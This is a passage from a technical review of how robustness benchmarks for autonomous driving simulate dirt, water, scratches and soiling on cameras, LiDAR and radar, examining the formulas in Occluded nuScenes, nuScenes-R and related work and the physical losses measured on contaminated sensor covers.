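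Kim, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Droplet Contamination on Camera Lens Surfaces*, measured how much real drops on a camera's glass cover reduce sharpness. Their measure, MTF50, is the fineness of detail at which the image keeps half of the original contrast. A 1-microlitre drop reduced MTF50 by about 10%, and a 10-microlitre drop reduced it by about 80%. On glass with a water-repellent coating, the drops stayed compact and the loss was at most 20%, whereas on uncoated glass they spread out and the loss averaged more than 60%. Under heavy spray, drops covered 44% of the coated surface and 55% of the uncoated one. MTF50 on the uncoated glass was already close to zero at the middle spray level. A setting such as "heavy rain" is therefore not enough to determine how blurred the image should be.

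### The four camera models in Occluded nuScenes

Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025), in *Descriptor*, the paper that presents Occluded nuScenes, give a formula for each of the four camera degradations in the dataset:

| Model | What the software does | What sets the strength |
|---|---|---|
| Dirt | Adds three layers of patches to the image | Opacity from 0.1 to 0.3, and density of patches |
| Water-blur | Blurs the image, then blends in a layer of droplets | Opacity of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 |
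| Scratches | Blends in a picture of scratches | The picture chosen |
| WoodScape soiling | Blurs the areas under a mask | Blur kernel 15, 51, 101 or 251 pixels wide |

The group wrote the scratch and soiling models itself and adapted the other two from public code by Baris, Li and colleagues. *Automotive DNN-Based Object Detection in the Presence of Lens Obstruction* (2025) describes their adjustable model of lens obstruction, which they designed to imitate real patterns.

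### Dirt

The dirt model divides the image into a 10 by 10 grid and places patches at random in each cell, with stronger patches where the image is bright. It scales, rotates and positions three layers of these patches at random, and then computes each pixel as:

I′ = clip(I + α × (M₀ + M₁ + M₂))

M₀, M₁ and M₂ are the three layers' values at that pixel, α is the opacity, and "clip" limits the result to the range 0 to 255. Because the formula adds the layers, dirt darkens the image only if their sum is negative. If the three values add up to −300 and α is 0.3, a pixel of 120 drops to 30. If they add up to +300, it rises to 210, which would look more like pale dust in sunlight. Kumar and colleagues do not give the sign or range of the values, so readers can't tell from the formula alone whether the dirt in the dataset darkens or brightens the image.

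The word "opacity" is also misleading. An opacity of 0.3 would normally leave 70% of the original visible. If each layer can reach −255, however, three overlapping layers at 0.3 lower a pixel's value by up to 230, which turns all but the brightest pixels black. This fits the paper's description of opaque patches that completely hide parts of the image. At 0.1, the three layers subtract at most 77. The group also varied the density of the patches across severity levels without publishing the densities, so α alone is not enough to recreate a level.

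Subtraction also affects contrast differently from real dirt. Subtracting 90 from two neighbouring pixels with values of 120 and 160 leaves 30 and 70, which are still 40 levels apart. Dirt that reduced both values to a quarter would leave 30 and 40, only 10 apart. The formula can therefore preserve more contrast than a real film of dirt in partly covered areas, while pixels that reach zero lose all detail. Making the patches stronger in bright areas reduces this error, because subtracting more from brighter pixels comes closer to multiplication.

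### Water-blur

The water-blur model first smears the image in one direction with a kernel, a small grid of weights derived from a droplet pattern. The software rotates and scales the kernel at random. It then blends the blurred image Ĩ with a layer O of randomly placed droplets:

I′ = (1 − α) × Ĩ + α × O

At an opacity of 0.3, a blurred value of 120 under a droplet value of 200 becomes 0.7 × 120 + 0.3 × 200 = 144. If O is black between the droplets and the software applies the formula everywhere, a blurred value of 120 there drops to 84, and these areas get darker as the opacity rises. If the software blends only inside the droplets, the value stays at 120. The paper does not specify which case applies.

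The blur affects the whole image and does not depend on opacity, so it would remain even if α were zero. The three levels therefore differ in how visible the droplets are, while the blur varies only with the randomly chosen kernel. This may be why image similarity fell by almost the same amount at opacities of 0.1 and 0.2.

Separate water drops distort the view where they sit and leave the gaps between them clear, so a uniform smear resembles them less than it resembles a film of water. *Clarity Amidst Blur* (Eberhardt, Brühl and colleagues, 2025) models the drops individually. It joins random points with Bézier curves, smooth curves defined by a few control points, to give each drop an irregular outline. It treats large drops separately because earlier methods had mostly neglected them. The *WaterDropletPerturber* in NRTK, a software package for testing image recognition, calculates how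 light bends as it passes from air into water. Users set the number and size of the drops, the angle of the glass and a random seed, which lets them generate the same drops again.

### Scratches

For scratches, Kumar and colleagues collected pictures of scratch marks from public sources and removed the backgrounds. The software blends one of these pictures, S, with the camera image:

I′ = (1 − α) × I + α × S

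In this formula, the transparency stored in the scratch picture determines α for each pixel. Where α is 0.8 and the scratch has a value of 230, an image pixel with a value of 90 becomes 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 230 = 202. Where α is zero, the image does not change.

The formula has the same structure as the optical equation of Gu and colleagues, with (1 − α) as the light that gets through and α × S as the added light, but it leaves out the defocus blur k, so the scratches appear as thin, sharp lines. A real scratch 0.1 millimetres wide across a 2-millimetre opening would block at most about 6% of the light for any pixel, with the loss spread over a broad band. It would be most noticeable when it scattered light from the sun or headlights. Sharp lines across the image are more plausible for a scratched cover some distance in front of a small lens.

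### WoodScape soiling masks

WoodScape, a driving dataset that Valeo recorded with fisheye cameras, includes images taken through soiled lenses, with the soiled areas labelled. Valeo's researchers also built SoilingNet, a project on recognising soiling. According to *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021), its data include both opaque and transparent soiling.

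Kumar and colleagues take only the outlines of the soiled areas from WoodScape images and convert each pattern into a binary mask, with 1 for a soiled pixel and 0 for a clean one. The shapes come from real lenses, but the mask no longer records whether the dirt was thick mud or a thin film. The outlines also come from fisheye cameras, and the same dirt would have a different shape and a softer edge on the ordinary cameras used in nuScenes.

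The dataset uses these masks to imitate fog or moisture on the lens. The software softens the edges of the binary mask with a Gaussian filter, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, and calls the result M′. It then computes:

I′ = I × (1 − M′) + G ∗ (I × M′)

G is the Gaussian filter. The first term keeps the clean part of the image, and the second blurs the soiled part and adds it back. But the filter also spreads the light of the soiled part over its surroundings. If the patch is small and the kernel is large, most of this light lands outside the patch, so the patch gets darker and the area around it gets brighter.

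The BEVFusion study by Kumar and colleagues gives the same formula with the unsoftened binary mask M, although one of its figure captions describes a smoothed mask. The choice of mask has a large effect. The table shows the pixel value at the centre of a square patch on a plain grey surface with a value of 120. The values are for a 251-pixel kernel with a standard deviation of 38 pixels, the default for that width in the image library OpenCV.

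| Width of patch | Binary mask | Softened mask | Blur that preserves brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 pixels | 29 | 107 | 120 |
| 100 pixels | 79 | 91 | 120 |
| 200 pixels | 118 | 107 | 120 |

Blurring a plain surface should leave it plain. But with the binary mask, the 50-pixel patch turns almost black, and the 100-pixel patch has a hard edge, with values of about 48 just inside it and 168 just outside. The softened mask avoids the hard edge and darkens the patches less, but it leaves much of the original detail in small patches. At the centre of the 50-pixel patch, M′ is only 0.24, so 76% of the sharp image remains. This may help explain why the soiling images differ from the originals far less than the dirt images do. Kumar and colleagues attribute that smaller difference to the translucency of the haze.

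To keep the brightness constant, the software could blur the complete image first and then use the mask to blend it with the original:

I′ = I × (1 − M′) + (G ∗ I) × M′

Another option is to divide the blurred soiled part by the blurred mask before blending. Neither paper's formula includes such a correction, so both formulas darken small patches unless the code corrects for it. With a 15-pixel kernel, the darkening is limited to a narrow band along the edge. A larger kernel can therefore change the degradation from a slight blur to a dark stain, and a network that handles one may fail on the other.

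The kernel settings are ambiguous as well. In *Descriptor*, Kumar and colleagues label the four kernel sizes with σ, the symbol for standard deviation, which is a different quantity from a kernel's width. The BEVFusion study reports neither value.

### Masks made from real mud

Yu and colleagues made the masks for nuScenes-R from photographs of mud on a transparent film rather than from formulas. They used spots of different sizes and moved and rotated the film over the lens to cover different parts of the view. Because the film lay on a real lens, each photograph includes the blur that the camera produces for mud at that distance. The scratch and dirt models have no step that captures this blur from a real camera.

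A photograph against a white background still doesn't show how much of the light in a spot came through the mud and how much the mud scattered. Suppose the background has a value of 200 and a thin spot has a value of 160. The mud might let 80% of the light through and add nothing, or it might let 50% through and add 60 levels. In front of a dark car with a value of 20, the first kind of mud would give 16 and the second, in the same light, would give 70. Gu and colleagues could separate the two effects with as few as two photographs of a checkerboard, with the black and white squares swapped in the second. The distinction matters less for thick mud, which blocks nearly all the light. Yu and colleagues set out to imitate this kind of non-transparent dirt.

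*Design and Performance Evaluation of a Dust Contamination Simulation Test Apparatus* (Jinhyeok, 2026) describes a programmable machine that deposits even layers of dust on automotive cameras, because dust applied by hand varies from test to test. For rain, *Effect of Adherent Rain on Vision-Based Object Detection Algorithms* pairs images taken through a wet windscreen with clear ones taken just after the wiper has passed. Most recordings of dirty lenses have no such nearly matching clean images, and pairs are scarce for other kinds of dirt. Li and Cao (2025) found in *Seeing through Unclear Glass* that most methods for removing dirt from images learn from synthetic data, and that the few based on real pairs dealt only with raindrops.

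### Rendered and generated dirt

Computer graphics can reproduce more of the optics than a blending formula. In *Let's See Clearly*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used the rendering program Blender to place a virtual sheet of glass between a camera and a video of a moving scene. They covered the glass with deformed particles mixed from three materials, one that bends light, one that emits light to imitate scattering, and one that dims the scene behind it. They varied the mixture at random to imitate dust, mud and moisture. A dirt-removal network trained only on these images also worked on real videos from dirty lenses. This suggests that the rendered dirt shares important features with real dirt, though it does not prove that both would affect an object detector equally.

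A neural network can also learn what soiling looks like. A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of a generator, which produces images, and a second network that tries to tell them from real ones, and training improves both. Valeo's researchers used a GAN to add soiling to clean images because they needed more training data for networks that detect soiling. *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* describes the results as very close to a really soiled lens. However, a GAN has no direct setting for how much light the dirt blocks, which is a drawback in a controlled test. Researchers would have to measure the severity afterwards and publish the finished images.

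### Whether the dirt stays in place

Dried mud stays on the same part of the lens for many frames while the scene moves behind it. Li and colleagues' method for cleaning up video depends on this, because a part of the scene hidden in one frame often reappears in the next, where the software can copy it. But an object that keeps the same position in the image, such as a car ahead driving at the same speed as the camera, can stay hidden behind a spot of mud for minutes.

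Drawing a new mask for each frame makes the test much too easy for networks that use several frames. Suppose random masks cover 20% of the image and a network combines four successive frames. If the masks are independent, the chance that they hide a given point in all four frames is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. If the software keeps one mask for the whole drive, the chance is 20% for a point that does not move in the image.

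BEVFusion's camera branch processes images from one moment at a time, so the choice between new masks and a fixed one mainly affects the average scores. New masks average the score over many positions of the dirt, while the score with a single fixed mask depends on whether the dirt happens to cover the sky or the road ahead. A reasonable compromise is to keep one mask for each 20-second scene and change it between scenes. In the BEVFusion study, Kumar and colleagues selected masks at random and do not mention keeping them fixed within a scene. Water drops are an intermediate case because they stay in place until they grow heavy enough to slide. In Kim and colleagues' tests, drops slid off the coated glass once they exceeded 5 microlitres and off the uncoated glass once they exceeded 10.

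### How many cameras and how much light

Occluded nuScenes contains altered images for all six cameras. Using all of them tests a car with no clean camera, but a splash from a passing lorry might hit only one side. Because the dataset stores each camera's images in a separate folder, users can combine altered images from one camera with clean images from the other five. Dirt covering half of one camera's view affects only about 8% of the pixels from all six, so the overall score may hardly change even if the detector misses everyone behind the dirt. Researchers therefore need a separate score for the affected direction.

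Opaque and translucent dirt also test different abilities. Opaque dirt blocks all light, so the network has to rely on the surrounding pixels, other cameras or other sensors. Translucent dirt lowers the contrast but preserves the edges of objects, so a network may still recognise them. In nuScenes-R, Yu and colleagues treat a fully covered camera as a separate case and delete its whole image. They reason that because a camera is less than a centimetre wide, an object that covers it will rarely cover only half.

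A real lens can have several of these faults at once. *Analysis of Automotive Camera Sensor Noise Factors and Impact on Object Detection* examined obstruction together with windscreen distortion and found that the combined performance loss was not the sum of the separate losses. Testing dirt and water separately therefore does not predict how a network will handle muddy water.

### Saving the altered images

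Saving an altered image can degrade it further. PNG preserves every pixel value, whereas JPEG discards some detail to save space. Kumar and colleagues list the data type of Occluded nuScenes as PNG but describe the stored camera images as JPEG. The original nuScenes images are already JPEGs, so saving the altered versions as JPEG would compress them a second time, including the areas without dirt. Comparing them with the originals would then measure the combined effect of the dirt and the extra compression.

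Baris and colleagues' results suggest that combining compression with obstruction can matter. They compressed images with H.264, a common video format, which a car might use to send camera data over its internal network. Detection remained stable when they compressed clean images by a factor of up to 70, but with obstruction added, accuracy fell by 7% to 90%. A second JPEG compression is usually much milder, so these results do not show how much harm it does. Researchers can check by resaving the clean images with the same JPEG settings and using those as the baseline.

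## Simulating lost LiDAR points and blocked LiDAR directions

Dirt on a LiDAR can reduce the number of points it delivers, whereas a dirty camera still delivers a full grid of pixels. The LiDAR records a point only if enough of the laser pulse returns to be detected as an echo. Dirt may therefore weaken every echo from a nearby car without removing any points, but remove all the points from a more distant car.

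### How dirt and water weaken the laser pulse

Pao, Howorth and colleagues (2024), in *Investigation of Automotive LiDAR Vision in Rain from Material and Optical Perspectives*, give the energy of the returning pulse as:

E_signal = E_transmitted × (σ / A_illuminated) × (A_receiver / πR²) × η_atmosphere² × η_system

R is the distance to the target, and σ is the target's cross-section, which measures how much light it reflects back. A_illuminated is the area the beam lights up, and A_receiver is the area of the receiving lens. The two η terms are the fractions of light that get through the air and the sensor's optics. The air term is squared because the pulse travels to the target and back.

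The pulse also crosses the sensor's cover twice. If a film of dirt lets through a fraction t of the light, the echo falls to t² of its strength with a clean cover, so a film that passes half the light leaves a quarter of the echo. For a target that catches the whole beam, the echo also weakens with the square of the distance, so the LiDAR's maximum detection range for such a target is proportional to t.

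Suppose a clean LiDAR can detect a pale car up to 200 metres away, and a dark car that reflects a quarter as much light up to 100 metres away. With the half-transparent film, these limits drop to 100 and 50 metres, so at 70 metres the LiDAR can no longer detect the dark car but still detects the pale one.

Dirt and ice can also reflect part of the pulse straight back, which may produce a false point at or just in front of the cover. Pao and colleagues set their LiDAR to report the first reflection because a car most needs to avoid the nearest object. With this setting, a strong echo from the dirt would replace the echo from the object behind it. Deleting points very close to the sensor removes the false point but does not recover the object's point.

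Water mainly bends the beam. In a computer model by Pao and colleagues, 91% of the laser's power reached the detector through a dry plastic cover, but only 10% did with a 1-millimetre drop in the way. A water film can also shift an object's apparent position.

### Measurements on contaminated covers

Park, Cho and colleagues (2023), in *An Automotive LiDAR Performance Test Method in Dynamic Driving Conditions*, drove a car with a front-mounted LiDAR through puddles on muddy tracks in Nevada. After one day, the sensor could detect almost nothing. They then spread mud on the cover of a Valeo Scala 2 LiDAR until visibility matched the level measured after the drives. The target was a 1.5-metre square that reflected half of the light and stood 5 metres away. With the cover fully coated, echo intensity fell by up to 95.1% and the number of points by up to 99.9%.

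In their sunlight test, artificial sunlight as strong as that in the Nevada desert reduced the mean intensity by 47% but the number of points by only 1.6%, from 80,656 to 79,310. The reference object was close enough for the weaker echoes to remain detectable. On a clear road at night, a black car up to 100 metres away returned weaker echoes than a white one but about as many points. In the rainy scene that Yu and colleagues recorded, however, the black car lost nearly all its points. Dark paint seems to reduce the number of points most when something else has already weakened the signal.

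A small opaque object may not blind a LiDAR. In *The Dead Bug Problem*, Ouster describes putting opaque stickers on its OS1-64 sensor and aiming it at a board that reflected 10% of the light, from 6, 12 and 18 metres away. The sensor still detected the board, with 47% less intensity. By the energy equation, this loss would shorten the maximum range for the same target by about 27%. The test was small, with three measurements per distance, and Ouster sells the sensor. But the result is physically plausible because a wide optical opening can collect light from around a small obstruction. Pao and colleagues note that the moving mirrors in some other LiDARs limit the beam to a few millimetres, so a raindrop can cover all of it.

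Pao and colleagues tested a LiDAR of this mirror type with a flat target 2.25 metres away. They placed single drops of 0.5 to 30 microlitres on covers with four coatings. Drops spread out most on the coating that attracted water and were almost spherical on the one that repelled it most strongly. The strongly repellent coating preserved the LiDAR's view best, followed by the water-attracting one. An ordinary water-repellent coating preserved it least, because its half-round drops bent the beams away from the target. The LiDAR also discarded any point with a reflectivity below 10%, so points could be lost even when a drop only weakened the beam.

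Kim and colleagues found that a water-repellent coating reduced the loss of sharpness in cameras. The amount of water on the glass therefore can't be used to compare severity between cameras and LiDARs, or even between two LiDARs with different covers.

The size of the dirty area is also an unreliable measure of how much signal a LiDAR loses. In *Experimental Analysis of Various Blockage Performance for LiDAR Sensor Cleaning Evaluation*, Son, Lee and colleagues (2023) applied dust mixtures and artificial bird droppings to LiDAR windows and fired crickets at them with an air gun. On a working LiDAR, the strength of the received signal varied widely depending on where the dirt was relative to the transmitter and receiver. They therefore ran their repeated cleaning tests on a separate window and measured the remaining dirt in photographs.

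### Random point dropout

The simplest model ignores intensity, distance and direction. In the Occluded nuScenes scripts, Kumar and colleagues delete p% of the LiDAR points at random, with p from 0 to 99:

N_retained = N × (1 − p/100)

If N is the original number of points and p is the percentage removed, a cloud of N = 30,000 points keeps 3,000 at p = 90. Kumar and colleagues chose uniform dropout in their BEVFusion study to avoid favouring any part of the scene.

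Each point has the same chance of survival, but each object does not. An object with n points loses all of them with a probability of about (p/100)ⁿ. At 90% dropout, a distant car with 20 points keeps 2 on average and vanishes with a probability of 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. A nearby car with 200 points keeps about 20, usually between 12 and 28. The table gives the probability that an object loses every point:

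| Points on the object | 60% dropout | 90% dropout | 99% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8% | 59% | 95% |
| 20 | 0.004% | 12% | 82% |
| 200 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 13% |

These are lower limits on the share of missed objects, because a detector may need more than one point. At 90% dropout, the 20-point car is left with at most one point in 39% of cases. Random dropout affects distant and small objects most because they have few points to begin with. A dirty cover also affects these objects most, but it removes distant ones because their echoes are weak. A dark car and a white car with 20 points each are therefore equally likely to survive dropout, but dirt is more likely to remove the dark car because its echoes are weaker.

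*Towards a Robust Sensor Fusion Step for 3D Object Detection* (2023) derives the random seed from each sample's unique identifier to make the draws repeatable.

### Blocked directions

Sector removal deletes all the points in certain directions and keeps the rest. The coarsest version in Occluded nuScenes removes the front, back, left or right half of the surroundings. It removes the front half by deleting every point with x > 0, where x is the forward coordinate.

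Kumar and colleagues also offer a narrower version, with angles such as 30, 60 or 90 degrees. The software computes each point's horizontal angle as θ = arctan(y/x) and, for a front sector of width α, deletes the point if:

x > 0 and |θ| ≤ α/2

For a 60-degree forward sector, a point 20 metres ahead and 10 metres to the side has an angle of 27 degrees, which is within the 30-degree limit, so the software deletes it. If the point is 15 metres to the side, the angle is 37 degrees and the software keeps it. The condition x > 0 is necessary because arctan(y/x) gives the same angle for a point straight ahead and a point straight behind. For a sector on the left or right, the software has to measure the angle from the sideways axis. If it kept the condition |θ| ≤ α/2, it would delete two thin wedges next to the forward and backward directions and leave most of the side intact.

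Removing a 90-degree sector deletes about as many points as 25% dropout if the points are evenly spread, but it affects individual cars very differently. With 25% dropout, a car with only five points has a 0.1% chance of losing all of them. Sector removal deletes every point on cars that lie entirely inside the sector, however near they are, and none on cars outside it. The blocked area also widens with distance, so a 30-degree sector is about 5 metres wide at 10 metres from the sensor and 27 metres wide at 50 metres.

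The rule ignores height, so the deleted region is a wedge from the ground to the sky, although Kumar and colleagues call it conical. A vertical strip of tape on the LiDAR housing would have a similar effect. A spot of mud would usually block only some of the beams. The nuScenes LiDAR spreads its 32 beams over about 40 degrees vertically, so a spot that covers 10 degrees would block about eight of them. It might hide the road surface nearby but not a truck farther away.

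Yu and colleagues narrow the LiDAR's view in nuScenes-R by converting the points to polar coordinates and, according to the paper, dropping those with an angle θ between −θ₀ and θ₀, where θ₀ is 0, 60 or 90 degrees. Taken literally, this rule removes nothing at 0, 120 degrees of the view at 60, and 180 degrees at 90. But one of the cases they want to imitate is a car with only a forward-facing LiDAR, which fits the opposite rule of keeping only the points inside the range. Under that rule, a setting of 0 leaves no points, as if the sensor had failed, and a setting of 60 leaves a view of 120 degrees. Anyone comparing results would need to check which rule the code uses, because at 60 degrees the opposite rule deletes twice as many directions as the stated one.

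Researchers could imitate a dirty cover more closely by dividing the view into patches, assigning each patch a transmission t, multiplying the strength of the echoes behind it by t² and deleting those that fall below the sensor's detection threshold. Removing a sector is the same as setting t to zero there. But driving datasets rarely contain the raw echo strength. Park and colleagues note that the meaning of "intensity" varies with the receiver and the signal processing, so researchers would need to know the sensor's threshold and how it calculates intensity.

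In *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), Possenti, Cianca and colleagues released a newer toolkit with 27 LiDAR faults at four strengths. They treat window contamination as a separate fault from fog and snow, and recognise that it can cause either blind spots or weaker signals. The toolkit can also apply a fault over consecutive frames. They did not calibrate the strengths against measurements, so "severe" does not correspond to any known amount of mud.

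### Missing beams, weak echoes and lost objects

Beam removal deletes whole horizontal rows of points. In *MSC-Bench*, Liu and colleagues remove 8, 16 or 20 beams from the 32-beam nuScenes data, which leaves 24, 16 or 12. *Towards a Robust Sensor Fusion Step for 3D Object Detection* keeps only 16, 4 or 1 beams.

Neighbouring beams in nuScenes are about 1.3 degrees apart, or 1.1 metres at a distance of 50 metres. Removing every second beam widens that gap to about 2.3 metres, so a car 1.5 metres tall can fall between two beams and receive no points. At 10 metres, the gap grows only from about 23 to 45 centimetres, and the car still receives several rows of points. The result also depends on which beams the software removes, since the upper ones may pass above nearby cars while the lower ones hit the road.

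The BEVFusion study compares its random dropout to earlier work that removed beams to model rain and partial blockage of the lens. They are not interchangeable, because 50% dropout thins every row, whereas removing 16 beams leaves half the rows complete. Liu and colleagues use beam removal to represent a different model of LiDAR. *Toward Robust LiDAR Semantic Segmentation for Real-World Deployment* (2026) likewise classes this "cross-sensor" test under sensor and hardware differences, not weather. Dirt would rarely cover the same few beams in every direction around the car.

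An incomplete echo is a return too weak for the detector to register. Possenti and colleagues attribute these weak returns to dark or absorbent materials. Liu and colleagues simulate them with drop ratios of 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95, but the benchmark applies these ratios to "some scan echoes", so the share of the whole cloud that disappears may be much smaller. This would explain why Liu and colleagues found that incomplete echoes alone had little effect on object detectors.

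Yu and colleagues imitate their black car by deleting points inside the labelled boxes of objects, with a probability of 0.5. This could mean that each object has a 50% chance of losing all its points, or that each point has a 50% chance of being deleted. A car with 20 points would vanish half the time in the first version, but only about once in a million cases in the second. Only the first version reproduces a car with almost no points next to a normal one. Both versions leave a gap in the ground points behind the car, where it blocked the beams in the original recording, and a network could learn to use this gap as a clue. Sector removal also removes this clue, because it deletes the ground points around the car.

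### Fog and snow simulators

Kumar and colleagues present random dropout as an imitation of fog or heavy rain. Real fog thins the point cloud much less evenly. *MUSES* (2024), a dataset recorded in different weather, gives the average number of LiDAR points per scan and their distribution over distance. Multiplying the two gives these changes relative to clear weather:

| Distance | Fog | Rain | Snow |
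|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 m | −17% | −19% | +12% |
| 20 to 40 m | −54% | −10% | −10% |
| Over 40 m | −83% | −4% | −31% |
| All points | −34% | −15% | +1% |

Dropout at 34% would match the total loss in fog but would leave far too many distant points and too few near ones. The loss in rain was closer to uniform, though slightly greater at short range. In snow, the total barely changed, so the point count alone would not show the loss at long range. The recordings show different scenes, which may explain some of these differences, especially the smaller ones. Some of the extra nearby points in snow may be reflections from snowflakes.

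Physics-based simulators calculate the loss for each point. In the model that Pao and colleagues cite for rain in the air, the returning power is proportional to e^(−2ζZ), where Z is the distance to the object and ζ, the extinction coefficient, describes how strongly the air weakens the beam. A common definition of visibility is the distance at which 5% of the light remains. With a visibility of 150 metres, an echo from 10 metres away keeps 67% of its strength, one from 50 metres keeps 14%, and one from 100 metres keeps 2%. A film of dirt on the cover removes the same share of an echo at any distance, so a fog simulator models a dirty sensor poorly even with adjusted settings.

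Fog also reflects light back to the sensor. Park and colleagues describe a simulator by Hahner and colleagues that treats fog as a "soft target", which reflects light from a range of depths instead of a single surface. The simulated sensor can therefore receive an echo from the fog as well as a weakened one from the object. Random dropout only removes points, without moving the remaining ones or changing their intensity.

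Liu and colleagues run a fog simulator at the same three visibilities as MultiCorrupt, from 300 to 50 metres. Their snow simulator represents snowflakes as opaque spheres, calculates how wet surfaces reflect the laser, and uses snowfall rates of 5, 35 and 70 millimetres per hour. Visibility and snowfall rate are physical quantities, unlike a dropout percentage, but the results still depend on the sensor and the scene. *WeatherMamba* cites measurements in which point loss varied with both the weather and the type of LiDAR. As a compromise, *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) includes a simpler method that randomly weakens or removes points, with probabilities based on their distance and intensity.

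### Whether earlier sweeps are degraded too

Detectors on nuScenes commonly merge the current, labelled sweep with the previous nine, so the effect of a simulated fault depends on how many of the ten sweeps the software alters.

A car with 20 points in each of ten sweeps has 200 in the merged cloud. If a script applies 90% dropout only to the labelled sweep, the car keeps about 182 points, and the merged cloud loses only 9% of its points. If the script thins all ten sweeps, the car keeps about 20. Similarly, if the script removes a sector from only one sweep, the detector can still find most of the missing objects in the other nine.

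Kumar and colleagues write that they remove points from "each sweep" in the dataset paper and from "each frame" in the BEVFusion study. This wording could mean that they thinned only the current sweep or the earlier sweeps as well. At 90% dropout, thinning only the current sweep would remove 9% of the points. That would hardly explain the 31-point drop in mAP that the BEVFusion study found for LiDAR alone at this dropout rate, so the group probably thinned the earlier sweeps too.

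Even with all ten sweeps altered, new random draws for each sweep make the test easier than real dirt would, just as new masks for each camera frame do. With independent draws, the car has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of losing all 200 points. Dirt that blocked a random 90% of directions would block the same ones in every sweep, so a car that stayed in the same position relative to the sensor would still have a 12% chance of losing all its points.

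Sector removal has a related problem when the vehicle turns. Dirt moves with the sensor, so the software should delete the sector from each sweep before aligning the sweeps. If it aligns them first and then cuts out a single sector, the gap will be in the wrong place in the earlier sweeps. At 20 sweeps per second, the oldest of the nine earlier sweeps was recorded 0.45 seconds before the current one, so if the vehicle is turning at 20 degrees per second, the gap in that sweep is off by 9 degrees.

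### Which side "left" means

Kumar and colleagues define the four half-planes as front (x > 0), back (x < 0), left (y < 0) and right (y > 0). These definitions do not fully match either coordinate system that nuScenes users are likely to work with. In the vehicle frame, x points forward and y points left. The raw point clouds are in the LiDAR's own frame, as *FlowCalib* (2026) notes, and in that frame x points right and y points forward.

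| Label in the paper | Rule | Side removed in the vehicle frame | Side removed in the LiDAR frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front | x > 0 | Front | Right |
| Back | x < 0 | Back | Left |
| Left | y < 0 | Right | Back |
| Right | y > 0 | Left | Front |

In the vehicle frame, left and right are swapped. In the raw LiDAR frame, all four labels are wrong, unless the released scripts rotate the points first. Swapping left and right may have little effect on an average score, but it would spoil a test that blocks the LiDAR and a camera on the same side, because the two faults would be on opposite sides. Mistaking the right for the front is worse, because results reported for a blocked forward view would come from tests in which the LiDAR still covered the road ahead. Users can check the front label by removing the points it selects and projecting the rest into the front camera's image, where almost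 none should appear if the label is correct.

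## Simulating blocked and failing radar

Automotive radar usually operates at about 77 gigahertz (GHz), with a wavelength of about 4 millimetres. Waves of this length lose little power in rain, snow or fog, so engineers rely on radar when bad weather impairs the cameras and the LiDAR. But a film of water less than a tenth of a millimetre thick on the radar's cover can halve the distance at which the radar detects a car.

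### Rain in the air and water on the cover

Engineers express signal losses in decibels (dB). A loss of 3 dB halves the power, a loss of 10 dB leaves a tenth of it, and successive losses add up. *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* gives a loss of about 10 dB per kilometre for a 77 GHz radar in heavy rain of 25 millimetres per hour, compared with about 35 dB for LiDAR in similar visibility. For snowfall of 10 millimetres per hour, the estimate for radar is about 6 dB per kilometre. A radar signal travels 200 metres to reach a car 100 metres away and return, so heavy rain weakens it by about 2 dB, which leaves 63% of the echo's power.

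In the road tests in *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2023), a car approached a sensor stand in four kinds of weather, and the radar received many returns from it in all four. Rain weakens the radar signal and also reflects part of it back to the radar, which *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026) calls backscattering. In the road tests, heavy rain produced far more of these false returns than light rain.

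As with LiDAR, a layer on the radome (the plastic cover in front of the antenna) weakens the signal on the way out and on the way back, and the fraction lost is the same at any distance.

### How a covered radar loses range

The radar equation gives the power of an echo:

P_received = P_transmitted × G² × λ² × σ / ((4π)³ × R⁴)

G is the antenna gain, which measures how strongly the antenna concentrates the signal in one direction, and λ is the wavelength. R is the distance to the object, and σ is its radar cross-section, which measures how strongly it reflects radar waves. Distance is raised to the fourth power because the signal spreads out on the way to the object and the echo spreads out again on the way back.

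A radar detects an object only if the echo exceeds a minimum power. If the layer costs a decibels each way, the echo loses 2a, and the maximum range shrinks to:

range with layer / range without = 10^(−2a/40)

A layer that attenuates the signal by 6 dB each way causes a total loss of 12 dB and reduces radar range to 10^(−12/40), or about 50%, of its original value. Because received radar power falls with the fourth power of range, the same loss reduces radar range less than LiDAR range. A film that transmits half the power each way halves LiDAR range but reduces radar range to 71%.

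The loss affects weak reflectors first. Suppose a clean radar detects a car up to 160 metres away and a pedestrian, who reflects a sixteenth as much, up to 80 metres away. A total loss of 12 dB reduces these distances to 80 and 40 metres. At 60 metres, the radar still detects the car but no longer detects the pedestrian.

### Measured losses from water, mud and snow

In *Millimetre wave propagation and scattering phenomena for automotive radar*, Chen (2016) measured the effect of water by placing a 4-millimetre-thick plastic plate between two antennas and covering it with layers of wet tissue paper. Each layer represented a water film 0.085 millimetres thick, and Chen averaged 20 measurements for each thickness. The results agreed closely with the theory for waves passing through flat layers.

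*Effects of Dust and Moisture Surface Contaminants on Automotive Radar Sensor Frequencies* (2025), from Halmstad University and Volvo Cars, reports similar measurements for standardised test dust and mud at 76 to 81 GHz. The last column below applies the range formula to the measured losses:

| Layer | Loss each way | Range left |
|---|---|---|
| Water, 0.085 mm | 6.2 to 6.6 dB | 47 to 49% |
| Water, 0.255 mm | 10.5 to 12.2 dB | 25 to 30% |
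| Water, 0.51 mm | 17.4 to 19.5 dB | 11 to 13% |
| Dry dust, heavy layer | up to 3 dB | at least 71% |
| Wet mud, fine dust | 10 to 13 dB in the wetter areas | 22 to 32% |
| Wet mud, coarse dust | over 20 dB in the thickest areas | under 10% |
| Dried mud, fine dust | up to 3 dB | at least 71% |

The water figures cover 75 to 85 GHz and include the plate's small loss. The mud figures describe the worst spots, so the range would fall this far only if the whole cover were like those spots. Water on a real car tends to form drops with gaps between them, so an even film is closer to a worst case.

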